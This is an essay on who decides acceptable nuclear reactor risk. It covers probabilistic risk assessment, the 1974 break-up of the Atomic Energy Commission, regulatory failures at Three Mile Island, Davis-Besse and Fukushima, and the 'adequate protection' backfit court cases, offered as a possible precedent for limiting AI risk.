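# Who decides how much nuclear risk is acceptable: independent regulators, their critics and the precedent for AI

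## What reactor risk is and who can approve it

A nuclear power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms into fragments that are highly radioactive. Nuclear safety regulation consists of the laws, licences and inspections a state uses to try to keep that material inside the plant. No design can guarantee this, so whoever licenses a reactor accepts some chance of an accident on behalf of the people who live around it. Since the 1980s, regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have set numerical limits on that chance. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite those limits as a possible model for limiting the risk of an AI catastrophe. People agree less about who had the right to choose them.

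In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated the first generation of power reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, now regulates power reactors. In Britain, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII) assessed designs and inspected plants. It was part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of industrial safety, which held the power to license nuclear sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has done this work as a separate body since 2014.

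### How a reactor accident harms people

The usual unit of radiation dose is the millisievert (mSv). A person in Britain gets about 2 mSv a year from natural sources, according to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for the public revised in 1992. Someone who receives 5,000 mSv within a few hours will probably die within weeks from loss of bone marrow. Regulators call this an early death, and only the most serious accidents could cause one outside the plant.

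Far more people would get small doses, which slightly raise their chance of dying of cancer, often decades later. HSE estimated that if 100,000 people each received 1 mSv, five of them would eventually die of cancer as a result. About 25,000 of them will die of cancer anyway, so nobody could tell which five deaths the radiation caused. The estimate is based mainly on people who received large doses, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It assumes that the harm shrinks in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero, which HSE thought reasonable although there was little or no direct evidence at low doses.

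The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did both kinds of harm. The trade journal Nuclear Engineering International breaks down the common estimate of about 4,000 deaths: 47 emergency workers who died of acute radiation sickness or later of other causes, nine children who died of thyroid cancer, and some 3,940 cancer deaths that experts project among roughly 586,000 recovery workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated districts. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected states, projected up to several thousand cancer deaths from the accident, compared with perhaps 100,000 from other causes in the same population. It warned that small changes in the assumptions change the projection greatly. The figure covers only the most exposed groups. If harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, deaths among the millions of people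 who received less radiation would add to it.

A count of radiation deaths leaves out much of the harm a reactor accident does. Chernobyl contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, about 160,000 people had left their homes by May 2012, according to Fukushima Prefecture, and around 23,000 were still away in February 2026. The prefecture's death toll at that date included 2,350 "disaster-related" deaths, meaning indirect deaths such as those from the strain of evacuation. These deaths come from the earthquake and tsunami as well as the reactor accident, and they are not radiation deaths.

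### The measures

Individual risk is the yearly chance that the plant kills one particular person, usually someone who lives nearby. The risk depends on which person is chosen. British assessors considered a hypothetical person where the danger is greatest, whereas the NRC's 1986 safety goals refer to the average person near the plant.

Societal risk is the chance and scale of harm to many people at once, including the wider disruption. A farmhouse and a suburb at the same distance from a reactor can have the same individual risk, but the suburb adds far more to the societal risk. HSE would have liked to add up the deaths, lost land and political shock of an accident and multiply the total by the accident's probability. It concluded that there was no agreed way to do this, so it used a cruder measure, the probability of an accident that kills a given number of people.

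Accident frequencies are measured per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Engineers most often quote core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the fuel. A core can be badly damaged without causing a disaster outside the plant. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania wrecked a core, but Chernobyl released about two million times as much radioactive iodine, based on the releases listed in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC guide (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

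### How an assessment reaches a number

Core damage is too rare for anyone to read its frequency at a given plant off past experience. Engineers calculate it instead, through a probabilistic risk assessment. They ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a web page for the public, divides the work into three levels: damage to the core, release from the plant, and harm outside it. In practice the chain runs like this:

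1. Analysts list the initiating events, meaning the things that could upset the plant: a broken pipe, a failed pump, a lost power line, an earthquake. They estimate how often each one happens, from operating records where these exist and from judgement where they do not.
2. For each initiating event they draw an event tree. The tree branches at every safety system that ought to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. A second diagram, the fault tree, breaks each system into its parts to estimate how often it fails.
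3. They multiply along each path through the tree. The paths that end in a damaged core, added together across all initiating events, give the core damage frequency.
4. For each of those paths they work out whether the containment, the heavy structure around the reactor, would hold, and if not, how much radioactive material would get out and of what kind.
5. They model where the material would go, given the wind and rain, and what dose people would receive, given where they live and how fast they could leave.
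6. They convert doses into early deaths and later cancers, and weight each outcome by its frequency.

HSE gave a simplified calculation for the third step. Suppose the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The reactor would then lose its water supply and keep running about once in 10 million years. The combined chance can be low even when each system is much more likely to fail. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, worked through a loss of feedwater in which five backup systems must all fail before the core overheats. Their chances of failing were 95, 26, 12, 32 and 28 percent, which multiply to a 0.3 percent chance of core damage once the feedwater is lost. The analyst still has to multiply that by how often feedwater is lost to get the frequency of core damage.

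Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If two emergency pumps share an electrical supply, one fault can stop both. HSE described how an assessor who spotted this might insist that one pump run on electricity and the other on steam. Much of the skill in an assessment lies in finding such links.

The last steps are easier to follow with some invented figures. Say a certain release happens once in a million reactor-years and gives the person at the fence 100 mSv. On HSE's factor that dose carries a 5 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer, so the release adds 5 in a billion a year to that person's individual risk. Say it also gives 100,000 people downwind an average of 10 mSv each. About 50 of them would eventually die. The average over time is then 0.00005 deaths per reactor-year, a tiny number that stands for a rare event with 50 victims. (Whether anyone should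 trust figures this small is a separate dispute.)

### One reactor and four hundred

A frequency that sounds remote for one plant can sound quite different for all of them. Take a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The owner of a single reactor who runs it for 40 years faces a chance of about 0.4 percent of wrecking the core. Now take 400 reactors, roughly the number in the world:

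400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 core-damage accidents a year

That is one accident every 25 years on average. If accidents happen independently, there is about a 37 percent chance that any given 25-year period will have none, and some chance that it will have two or three.

Siu and colleagues did the same calculation for the United States by adding up the plants' own estimates. They got about 0.005 core-damage accidents a year, or a 5 percent chance of at least one in ten years. They stressed that this estimate holds only if the fleet and its rules don't change.

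Regulators license plants one at a time, and nobody has the job of approving the total risk from all the world's reactors. A country that doubles its fleet without making each reactor safer doubles its expected accidents, even though every plant still meets the same limit. HSE wrote that the risk from the whole family of reactors is what counts, and that there must be some maximum number a country could tolerate, but it could not say what that number was. It also pointed out that British calculations left out French reactors where an accident could affect southern Britain.

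### Farmer's line

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state's nuclear research body, made the first well-known attempt to turn such calculations into a rule. Until then safety assessors had mostly checked whether a plant could survive a fixed list of serious accidents. Farmer wanted them to estimate how often each accident would happen and how bad it would be, and to accept worse accidents only if they were less likely.

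Griesmeyer and Okrent, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, describe Farmer's proposal in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981). Farmer drew a graph with the size of the release, measured in radioactive iodine, on one axis and its frequency on the other. A design was not good enough if an accident's estimated frequency lay above a line that sloped down across the graph. The line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so an accident with ten times the release had to be about 32 times rarer. Large accidents would then contribute less to the expected harm than small ones. Farmer also suggested an overall criterion of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year, or fewer than four a year for 400 reactors.

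Later British papers gave the line a slope of −1 instead. An accident that releases ten times as much then has to be only ten times rarer, so accidents of every size can contribute equally to the expected release. Reactor physics cannot settle which slope is right, because that depends on whether a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents, and by how much. The line also did not account for how many people live near the plant, so the limits it implied for deaths varied from site to site.

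At the same conference, Adams and Stone of the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state utility for England and Wales, proposed a limit on individual risk. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Adams and Stone thought government should decide the number. They still suggested one, arguing that an added risk would hardly be noticeable if it were smaller than the existing differences in death rates between England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland.

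### Who can say that it is safe enough

In the first two decades of American licensing, AEC staff judged whether there was reasonable assurance against "undue risk", but they did not directly ask how safe was safe enough or put a figure on the risk that remained, as the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts. Putting numbers on the risk made that question harder to avoid but did not settle it. The NRC calls an activity safe if people judge its risks acceptable, so its definition of safety includes a value judgement.

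People could accept every figure in an assessment and still disagree about what to count. By HSE's estimate, a person who dies early in an accident loses about 35 years of life on average, and one who dies of a later cancer loses about 15. Counting lives gives the two deaths equal weight, while counting years gives the cancer death a little under half the weight of the early one. The people who live beside a plant bear most of its risk, though its customers may live far away, and some of the harm falls on people not yet born.

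Griesmeyer and Okrent argued that a reactor's risk can be judged acceptable only by comparison with the alternatives, including coal, imported oil and building nothing. But in the United States the decision to build a power station was usually separate from the regulation of its safety, and they doubted that the NRC had the authority to choose between ways of generating electricity. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that a safety regulator can decide alone how much risk is acceptable, since it examines the danger in detail but has little say over the benefit.

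HSE reached a similar conclusion about its own role, writing that it was "for Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power" against the risks.

Several institutions can claim the authority to decide how much reactor risk is acceptable. A legislature can set a level of risk by statute or, as Congress did in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, require "adequate protection" and let a regulator decide what that means. A court can rule on whether the regulator stayed within its powers. A public inquiry can hear objectors before a minister decides on a particular plant. Voters can decide by referendum, states can bind one another by treaty, and an elected government can instruct the regulator or change its mandate.

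Some people would let an expert regulator set the acceptable level of risk. Others would do so only if the regulator publishes its limits and defends them in public. A third group thinks parliament must decide anything so serious, and a fourth would ask voters directly. Neighbouring states object that fallout can reach people who had no say under any of these arrangements. Some people also think an elected government may overrule a regulator it finds too cautious. Much of the argument depends on two questions of fact: whether the risks people already live with show what they would accept, and whether calculated accident frequencies are reliable enough to serve as limits.

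## Separating the regulator from the promoter: the 1974 break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

Anyone who wants an expert regulator to decide how much reactor risk is acceptable has to say which experts should decide and whom they should work for. The oldest American answer is that they should not work for a body that must make the industry succeed, because such a body, on this argument, cannot be trusted to decide how much risk the industry may impose.

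The argument for separating the regulator from the promoter applies even when officials are honest. Officials who are trying to get plants built see the effects of caution at once, when a project is delayed or an investor withdraws. Too little caution could lead to an accident, but probably not while they are in office. When the evidence is thin, judging safety requires many uncertain decisions, and these officials will tend to make them in the plant's favor. Outsiders can't measure that bias, so even when the officials are right that a plant is safe, people have little reason to believe them.

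### One agency, two duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It also left the AEC responsible for making weapons, encouraging commercial reactors and protecting the public from them. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Walker and Wellock, both historians at the NRC, are fairly generous to the AEC's staff. Others saw trouble as early as 1956, when a law review article said that Congress had "tried to have its cake and eat it, too" (quoted in Gross, 1976, *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*).

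The first test came that same year, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public.

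While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, then revealed what the advisory committee had concluded. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the committee's report, and offered one to its congressional oversight committee only if it kept the report secret. In August 1956 the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They made it "conditional", meaning that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue one in such a case, but said that waiting might delay a very important program.

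In Walker and Wellock's account, the AEC considered the growth of nuclear power more urgent than safety but not more important, and its officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors. This seems to describe the conflict better than the charge that the AEC did not care about safety.

Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent and requiring public hearings and the publication of the committee's reports on licence applications. The oversight committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit good people.

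### The disputes that discredited the AEC

Utilities ordered reactors in a rush from the mid-1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while their licensing and inspection work grew roughly sevenfold. The reactors also got much bigger, and utilities wanted to put them nearer to cities. The AEC informally ruled out sites inside cities, such as one Consolidated Edison had proposed in New York, but was more open to suburban ones. Distance had been one of the main protections against an accident, so building closer meant relying more on the safety equipment inside the plant.

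Part of that equipment was the emergency core cooling system, which floods the reactor with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if this system failed in a large reactor, the molten core might break through the containment. Safety therefore depended on the system working, but there was little experimental evidence that it would. The AEC had planned a test reactor to find out, but diverted money from it to the breeder program.

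In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the coolant escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of that water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the break instead. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not show that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected it, and it cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict such accidents.

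The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from Congress, and issued interim rules in June 1971 before its task force had finished. When critics and some of its own laboratory scientists objected, it held hearings that took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one. By then the public had watched the AEC's experts disagree about whether the rules were adequate.

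In the dispute over radiation standards, by contrast, the AEC had a reasonable factual defence. Its rules allowed a member of the public up to 5 mSv a year from a plant, and an average of 1.7 mSv across large populations. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, suggested that if every American received the permitted population dose, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year. They later raised this to 32,000. The AEC replied that they had extrapolated from much higher doses and that the whole country could never receive such an exposure. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC that the real risk was far smaller.

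The first figure was not a wild one, however. HSE's later estimate of five deaths for every 100,000 people who each receive 1 mSv gives almost the same answer for the 200 million or so Americans of the time:

200,000,000 × 1.7 × 5/100,000 = 17,000 deaths for each year of exposure

The AEC's stronger argument was therefore that nobody would receive the dose. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity the rules allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of what they allowed in gases. But such low releases made the high limits hard to justify. In 1971 the AEC proposed new design objectives that would cut the permitted releases by a factor of about 100, though critics doubted that it would enforce them.

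The AEC's most damaging court defeat concerned environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. Fearing longer licensing delays, the AEC decided to rely on other agencies' assessments and to let its licensing boards consider environmental questions only if somebody raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act".

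A new chairman, James Schlesinger, accepted the ruling and told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight its political and commercial battles. By then, some people already distrusted government experts. Walker and Wellock quote a student who had just heard a government radiation expert debate one of the AEC's critics. The student said the expert sounded good, "but we can't believe him. He works for the government."

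### The Energy Reorganization Act

Critics of nuclear power wanted to split the AEC because they thought it was too soft on the industry. Many supporters wanted this too, partly because a discredited regulator was bad for business. President Nixon proposed the split in June 1973 as part of a plan to reorganise energy research, and the Arab oil embargo that autumn made it urgent. Nixon hoped that a separate agency would license plants faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since asked how a new agency could satisfy such different expectations. Chet Holifield, one of the split's sponsors in the House, had denounced Strauss over the breeder permit in 1956 and tried that same year to make the AEC build six reactors of its own.

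*Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, called the AEC's regulatory side "weak and undernourished". Regulation accounted for $54 million of the $386 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors in the 1974 budget year, or 14 percent, up from under 4 percent in 1969. Regulators made up 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff.

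The committee also thought the administration's bill did not separate regulation from promotion enough. Under that bill, the AEC's commissioners would have moved to the new agency without fresh Senate confirmation, and the agency would have depended on the promotional side or outside contractors for safety research. The emergency cooling affair had shown that a regulator isn't very separate if it has to ask the promoter whether a safety system works. The committee wanted the new agency to have its own research staff.

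President Ford signed the Act on October 11, 1974, and both successor agencies began work the following January. The larger one, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), took over reactor development, uranium enrichment, nuclear weapons and the AEC's national laboratories, along with research on coal, solar power and other energy sources. It became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over licensing and regulation, with its own research office. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a file of advice to Ford on whether to sign, put ERDA's first-year budget at $4.2 billion and its staff at 7,124, compared with about $140 million and 1,900 people for the NRC.

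The U.S. Code section *Establishment and transfers* set up the NRC, with five commissioners to run it. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, for staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may hold another job. The president chooses one of them as chairman and can change that choice at any time, but may remove a commissioner from office only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

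The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that wording of this kind normally prevents a president from dismissing someone over a policy disagreement, but that officials may go along with the president anyway. The protection may not last, because in March 2026 the Supreme Court was considering, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, whether such limits on removal are constitutional. The question has mattered more to the NRC since 2025, when President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules.

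Congress had debated at length who should judge nuclear risk, but the 1974 Act did not say how much risk a reactor could impose or how the commissioners should work that out. It transferred "all the licensing and related regulatory functions" to the NRC, finding this to be in the public interest. The commissioners inherited the 1954 Act's requirement of adequate protection, which Congress had never defined. The Senate committee's version of the bill would have required the new agency to report every year on the benefits, costs and risks of nuclear power, which might have given Congress a basis for setting a limit, but that version did not set one either.

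### Three failures and what the inquiries found

The separation made some difference. The AEC had commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, a large calculation of accident risks, whose summary made nuclear power look very safe compared with other hazards. Outside experts complained that the data did not support the summary, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of it. An agency that also promoted nuclear power would have found that harder to do.

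The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The AEC and the NRC had both concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid much less attention to small failures. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned operators.

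President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. It reported in October 1979 that the NRC, as then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived, and that the NRC had at times put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. That is perhaps unsurprising, since the 1974 Act had moved the AEC's regulators across largely intact and the NRC was only four years old. More surprisingly, the Kemeny commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. It evidently thought that a regulator could be independent of the industry without being independent of the president. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

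The NRC was more than two decades old by the time of the events at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, so its youth can't explain them. In 2001 its staff were worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of reactors of this type, and they drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the plant run until the middle of February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the coolant.

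The NRC's own inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The inspector general also found that the NRC had in effect required proof that the plant was dangerous before it would act, when it should have required FirstEnergy to show that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman rejected these findings. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running. It's hard to say how much the NRC's leniency and the employees' deception each contributed to the decision.

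Japan had never properly separated regulation from promotion as the United States had. Its regulator before the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all electrical power. The regulators did not make TEPCO address the risk. Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with a new one outside the economy ministry.

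The Japanese case is good evidence that it is dangerous for one ministry to both promote and regulate nuclear power. But the Diet commission also found that the regulators knew less than the companies did and deferred to them, and moving the regulator to another ministry doesn't fix that. The two American cases show that a regulator can be lenient after separation too. We can't tell from these cases how often separation works, because inquiries are held after failures, not when a regulator is strict and no accident happens.

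### Dependence on the industry

Regulators can come to share an industry's outlook even when they have no duty to promote it. Lawyers call this capture, and critics had accused the AEC of it for years. Gross quotes one group of writers who described a "complex web of shared values, friendships and consultantships" between the AEC and the people it dealt with. The 1974 Act could not change the fact that most nuclear engineers learn the trade in the industry or alongside it, or that the company that runs a plant knows more about it than any inspector.

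The critics' other remedy was to have outsiders challenge licence applications. The 1954 Act let people with an interest in a licensing case take part in it, and they could call evidence and cross-examine witnesses. These "intervenors" forced the AEC's staff to give reasons, and they exposed problems with core cooling and radiation releases. But they had little money or expertise compared with a utility. By the time a hearing opened, the staff had usually spent about a year working through the application with the company and had settled most of their doubts. The AEC rarely refused a permit. The Senate committee's bill would have made the new regulator supply intervenors with technical studies, which suggests the committee did not expect separating the regulator from the promoter to be enough.

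### The complaint that a separate regulator is too cautious

Many people in the industry think separation made the NRC too cautious. They argue that a regulator with no duty to secure the benefits of nuclear power is blamed for accidents but not for plants that never get built, so it will keep adding requirements even if more people die from coal smoke as a result. The case against letting a promoter regulate also infers an agency's behavior from its incentives, and on that basis the two arguments are equally plausible.

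The history gives limited support to the argument that the break-up held back nuclear power. Utilities complained just as bitterly when the AEC was both regulator and promoter. In the 1960s one executive called its licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition" and said that the staff had "no serious economic discipline". Hearings were not the main cause of delay either. Gross cites a Federal Power Commission survey of 28 plants due to start up in 1973, in which poor labour productivity accounted for 84 plant-months of delay, late equipment for 68 and legal challenges for nine. After a pause following Three Mile Island, the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors for full power in nine years.

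Counting licences can miss the effect of regulation, because a regulator can approve every application and still make reactors so expensive that utilities stop applying. American utilities ordered no new plants for many years after 1978, but rising costs and weaker demand for electricity could also explain that, so the lack of orders doesn't show that the NRC was too strict.

The complaint is more convincing about who weighs the benefits. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the AEC for most of the 1960s, often argued that nuclear power was cleaner than coal. The argument was serious, but the AEC was badly placed to make it because it was known to want reactors built. The NRC had more credibility on safety but no mandate to choose between reactors and coal. Congress could have made that choice in 1974 and told the NRC how much risk to accept in return, but it did not.

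## Leaving "adequate protection" to the regulator: US law and the backfit cases

Congress requires "adequate protection" of the public but never put a number on acceptable reactor risk. An expert agency works out what the standard means for a particular pump or sea wall, and courts step in if the agency goes beyond the statute. Supporters of this arrangement think it is the right way to divide the work.

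Legislators can't judge whether a plant needs a third emergency generator, and a list of required equipment written into the 1954 statute would soon have been out of date. The law instead requires "adequate protection", and courts have to hold the NRC to a phrase that could mean almost anything. Much of the litigation has been about cost, particularly whether the NRC may leave a risk in place because removing it would be too expensive.

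### The statute and the Detroit breeder

Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to make sure that a plant will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The NRC often uses "no undue risk" to mean the same thing. Section 161 permits but does not require the NRC to make rules "to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property".

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the Supreme Court restored a construction permit for the breeder reactor near Detroit. Three labour unions had opposed the permit, and an appeals court had set it aside. The justices held that Congress had intended licensing to go in steps. To allow construction, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk. It had to make the definite finding of adequate protection later, before the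 reactor could operate. The justices also held that the AEC did not need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city.

The unions argued that once the company had spent its money, the AEC would find it very hard to refuse an operating licence. The Court answered that the AEC had no authority to take that investment into account, and that the company was building at its own risk. The Court would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers. This settled the law on sunk costs, but it didn't really answer the unions' worry about how officials behave under pressure.

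### Complaints about the 1970 rule

Engineers keep learning about a reactor's weaknesses after it has been licensed. A backfit is a new safety requirement that the regulator imposes on a plant it has already licensed to build or operate. Under a 1970 rule, the AEC could order a backfit if it would give "substantial, additional protection" that public health and safety required, but the rule did not explain how to judge whether a backfit met that test.

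By the end of the 1970s the rule had critics on both sides. The Kemeny commission complained that it had not made the NRC look systematically at whether older plants needed improving. The industry complained of too many backfits and put their cost at up to $90 million for each of the 35 oldest plants. In 1985 the head of the NRC's own reform task force wrote that past backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some cases have made plants less safe.

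GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, suggests that both complaints could be true. The auditors found that NRC staff had not analysed whether individual backfits would substantially improve safety. Instead, staff raised questions while reviewing a utility's application for an operating licence, and the utility usually agreed to the changes because a delay would cost more. Two utilities spent about $100,000 per plant on instruments to monitor a chemical that helps control the nuclear reaction, but the NRC later decided that accidents involving the chemical were not a significant risk to the public. In another case, a revised test for emergency diesel generators made them less reliable. Staff who work this way can require a lot of minor equipment at a new plant and never address a serious weakness in an old one.

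### The cost test of 1985

Under the NRC's 1985 rule, a backfit still had to increase protection substantially, but the increase now also had to justify the cost. For each proposed backfit, staff had to write an analysis covering nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of shutting the plant down, and whether the extra complexity might itself be dangerous. The cost test did not apply if a plant needed the backfit to comply with its licence or existing rules, or to avoid undue risk.

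Despite these exceptions, cost could still influence where the NRC set the minimum standard for safety. In its explanation of the rule, the NRC wrote that the exceptions did not cover "new or modified interpretations" of undue risk, and its lawyers confirmed this in court. Before tightening the standard, the NRC would therefore ask whether the benefits justified the cost to the companies. Once it had set the new standard, every plant had to meet it regardless of cost.

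The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) sued, arguing that the Act forbade the NRC to consider cost in any backfit decision at all.

### The two-tier reading

A federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. Mikva (1987), writing for the court in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, read the Act as having two tiers. Section 182(a) sets the minimum, under which the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, without considering cost in either step. Section 161 allows the NRC to demand more. Because the NRC need not use this power, it may consider cost when deciding whether to.

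Section 182(a) mentions only health and safety, and Mikva pointed out that Congress asked for cost-benefit analysis when it wanted one, as it had for flood control in 1936. In the 1974 hearings on breaking up the AEC, an industry representative had urged Congress to make the regulator show that added safety was worth the money. Chet Holifield replied that this would undoubtedly involve some changes to the Atomic Energy Act, and that the bill was about organisation. Mikva also relied on the Detroit case, although he admitted that it dealt only with money a company had already spent.

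The court adopted an argument from a 1973 licensing decision about the Maine Yankee plant. Some parties had asked the AEC to weigh a plant's risks against its benefits. The AEC refused, reasoning that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". Need doesn't change the size of the risk, but it may affect whether protection is adequate, since the word seems to raise the question "adequate for what?" Mikva accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and quoted an earlier Supreme Court observation that few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. But people accept the risks of driving largely because they want to get somewhere. If that comparison helps to set the minimum level of protection, that minimum already reflects some judgement about benefits.

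Judge Stephen Williams agreed with the result but did not join the court's ruling on section 182(a), because the NRC had not claimed that the section let it consider cost. He imagined a severe energy shortage in which a very expensive safety measure would save a few lives, but closing the reactors that couldn't afford it might kill more people through economic disruption. Williams thought such a crisis unlikely, and Congress could amend the Act if one came. Still, his example shows that a regulator that ignores cost can overlook deaths caused by its own safety requirements.

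Williams also gave the best reason for letting the NRC consider cost when it requires more than adequate protection. Some improvements are cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to either require such an improvement everywhere, perhaps closing old plants for little gain, or not require it even in new plants, where it was plainly worth having.

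### One flood wall in both tiers

An invented case shows how much depends on the choice of tier. A new study finds that a flood could disable a plant's emergency pumps. A flood wall would cost $30 million and cut the yearly chance of a large release from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. The plant has 20 years left to run, and a large release would cause $50 billion in damage.

If the NRC decides that the plant does not give adequate protection without the wall, it must order the work even if the owner would rather close. Cost may still help to choose between the wall and some other fix, provided both are good enough. If the NRC decides that the plant is already adequate, it has to ask whether the extra protection is substantial and worth the money:

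0.000009 × 20 × $50 billion = $9 million

The benefit is less than a third of the cost, so on these figures the NRC would not order the wall. (If the damage were $500 billion, the benefit would be $90 million, well above the cost.) The same flood and wall can fall into either tier, depending on a prior judgement about whether the plant was adequately protected without the wall, which the calculation can't determine.

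### Why the NRC would not define the floor

The NRC issued a revised rule in June 1988. It kept the cost test for improvements beyond adequate protection, but stated that the NRC would not consider cost in "defining, redefining, or enforcing" adequate protection itself. If a plant needed a backfit to reach that level, the NRC would always require it.

UCS went back to court, arguing mainly that nothing in the new rule stopped cost from influencing the definition of "adequate protection". Officials who know that a finding of inadequacy will force a company to spend $30 million can avoid the expense by finding the plant's existing protection adequate. They can do this without mentioning money, and may not even notice that they are considering it. UCS therefore wanted the rule to include "objective criteria" for telling necessary measures from optional ones.

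The NRC refused to write a general definition of adequate protection. It maintained that it could decide what adequate protection required by applying engineering judgement to all the relevant facts. It normally presumed that a plant that complied with its rules was safe enough, but new information could overturn that presumption. It had adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, but did not treat them as a definition of adequate protection.

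In July 1989 the court upheld the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. Mikva (1989) again wrote the opinion, which left UCS free to challenge how the NRC applied the rule in future. Such a challenge is difficult because the challenger has to show that cost influenced a judgement which the NRC explained in engineering terms.

The NRC had a point about flexibility, since a fixed list of criteria might have missed the next unexpected hazard. Whoever chose the criteria could also have considered cost. But published criteria would have applied equally to every plant, and outsiders could have debated them before a particular company's money was at stake. The inspector general found that the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running largely to spare its owner money. That finding is disputed, but it suggests that the critics' fear was reasonable.

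### Moving the floor after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 led the NRC to revise its view of what American plants needed, and a year later it issued three orders. The first required plants to prepare for external events, such as floods and earthquakes, beyond those they were designed to withstand. The second required certain boiling-water reactors to have reliable hardened vents, which are strong pipes through which operators can release pressure before it breaks the containment. The third required better instruments for monitoring the pools that hold used fuel.

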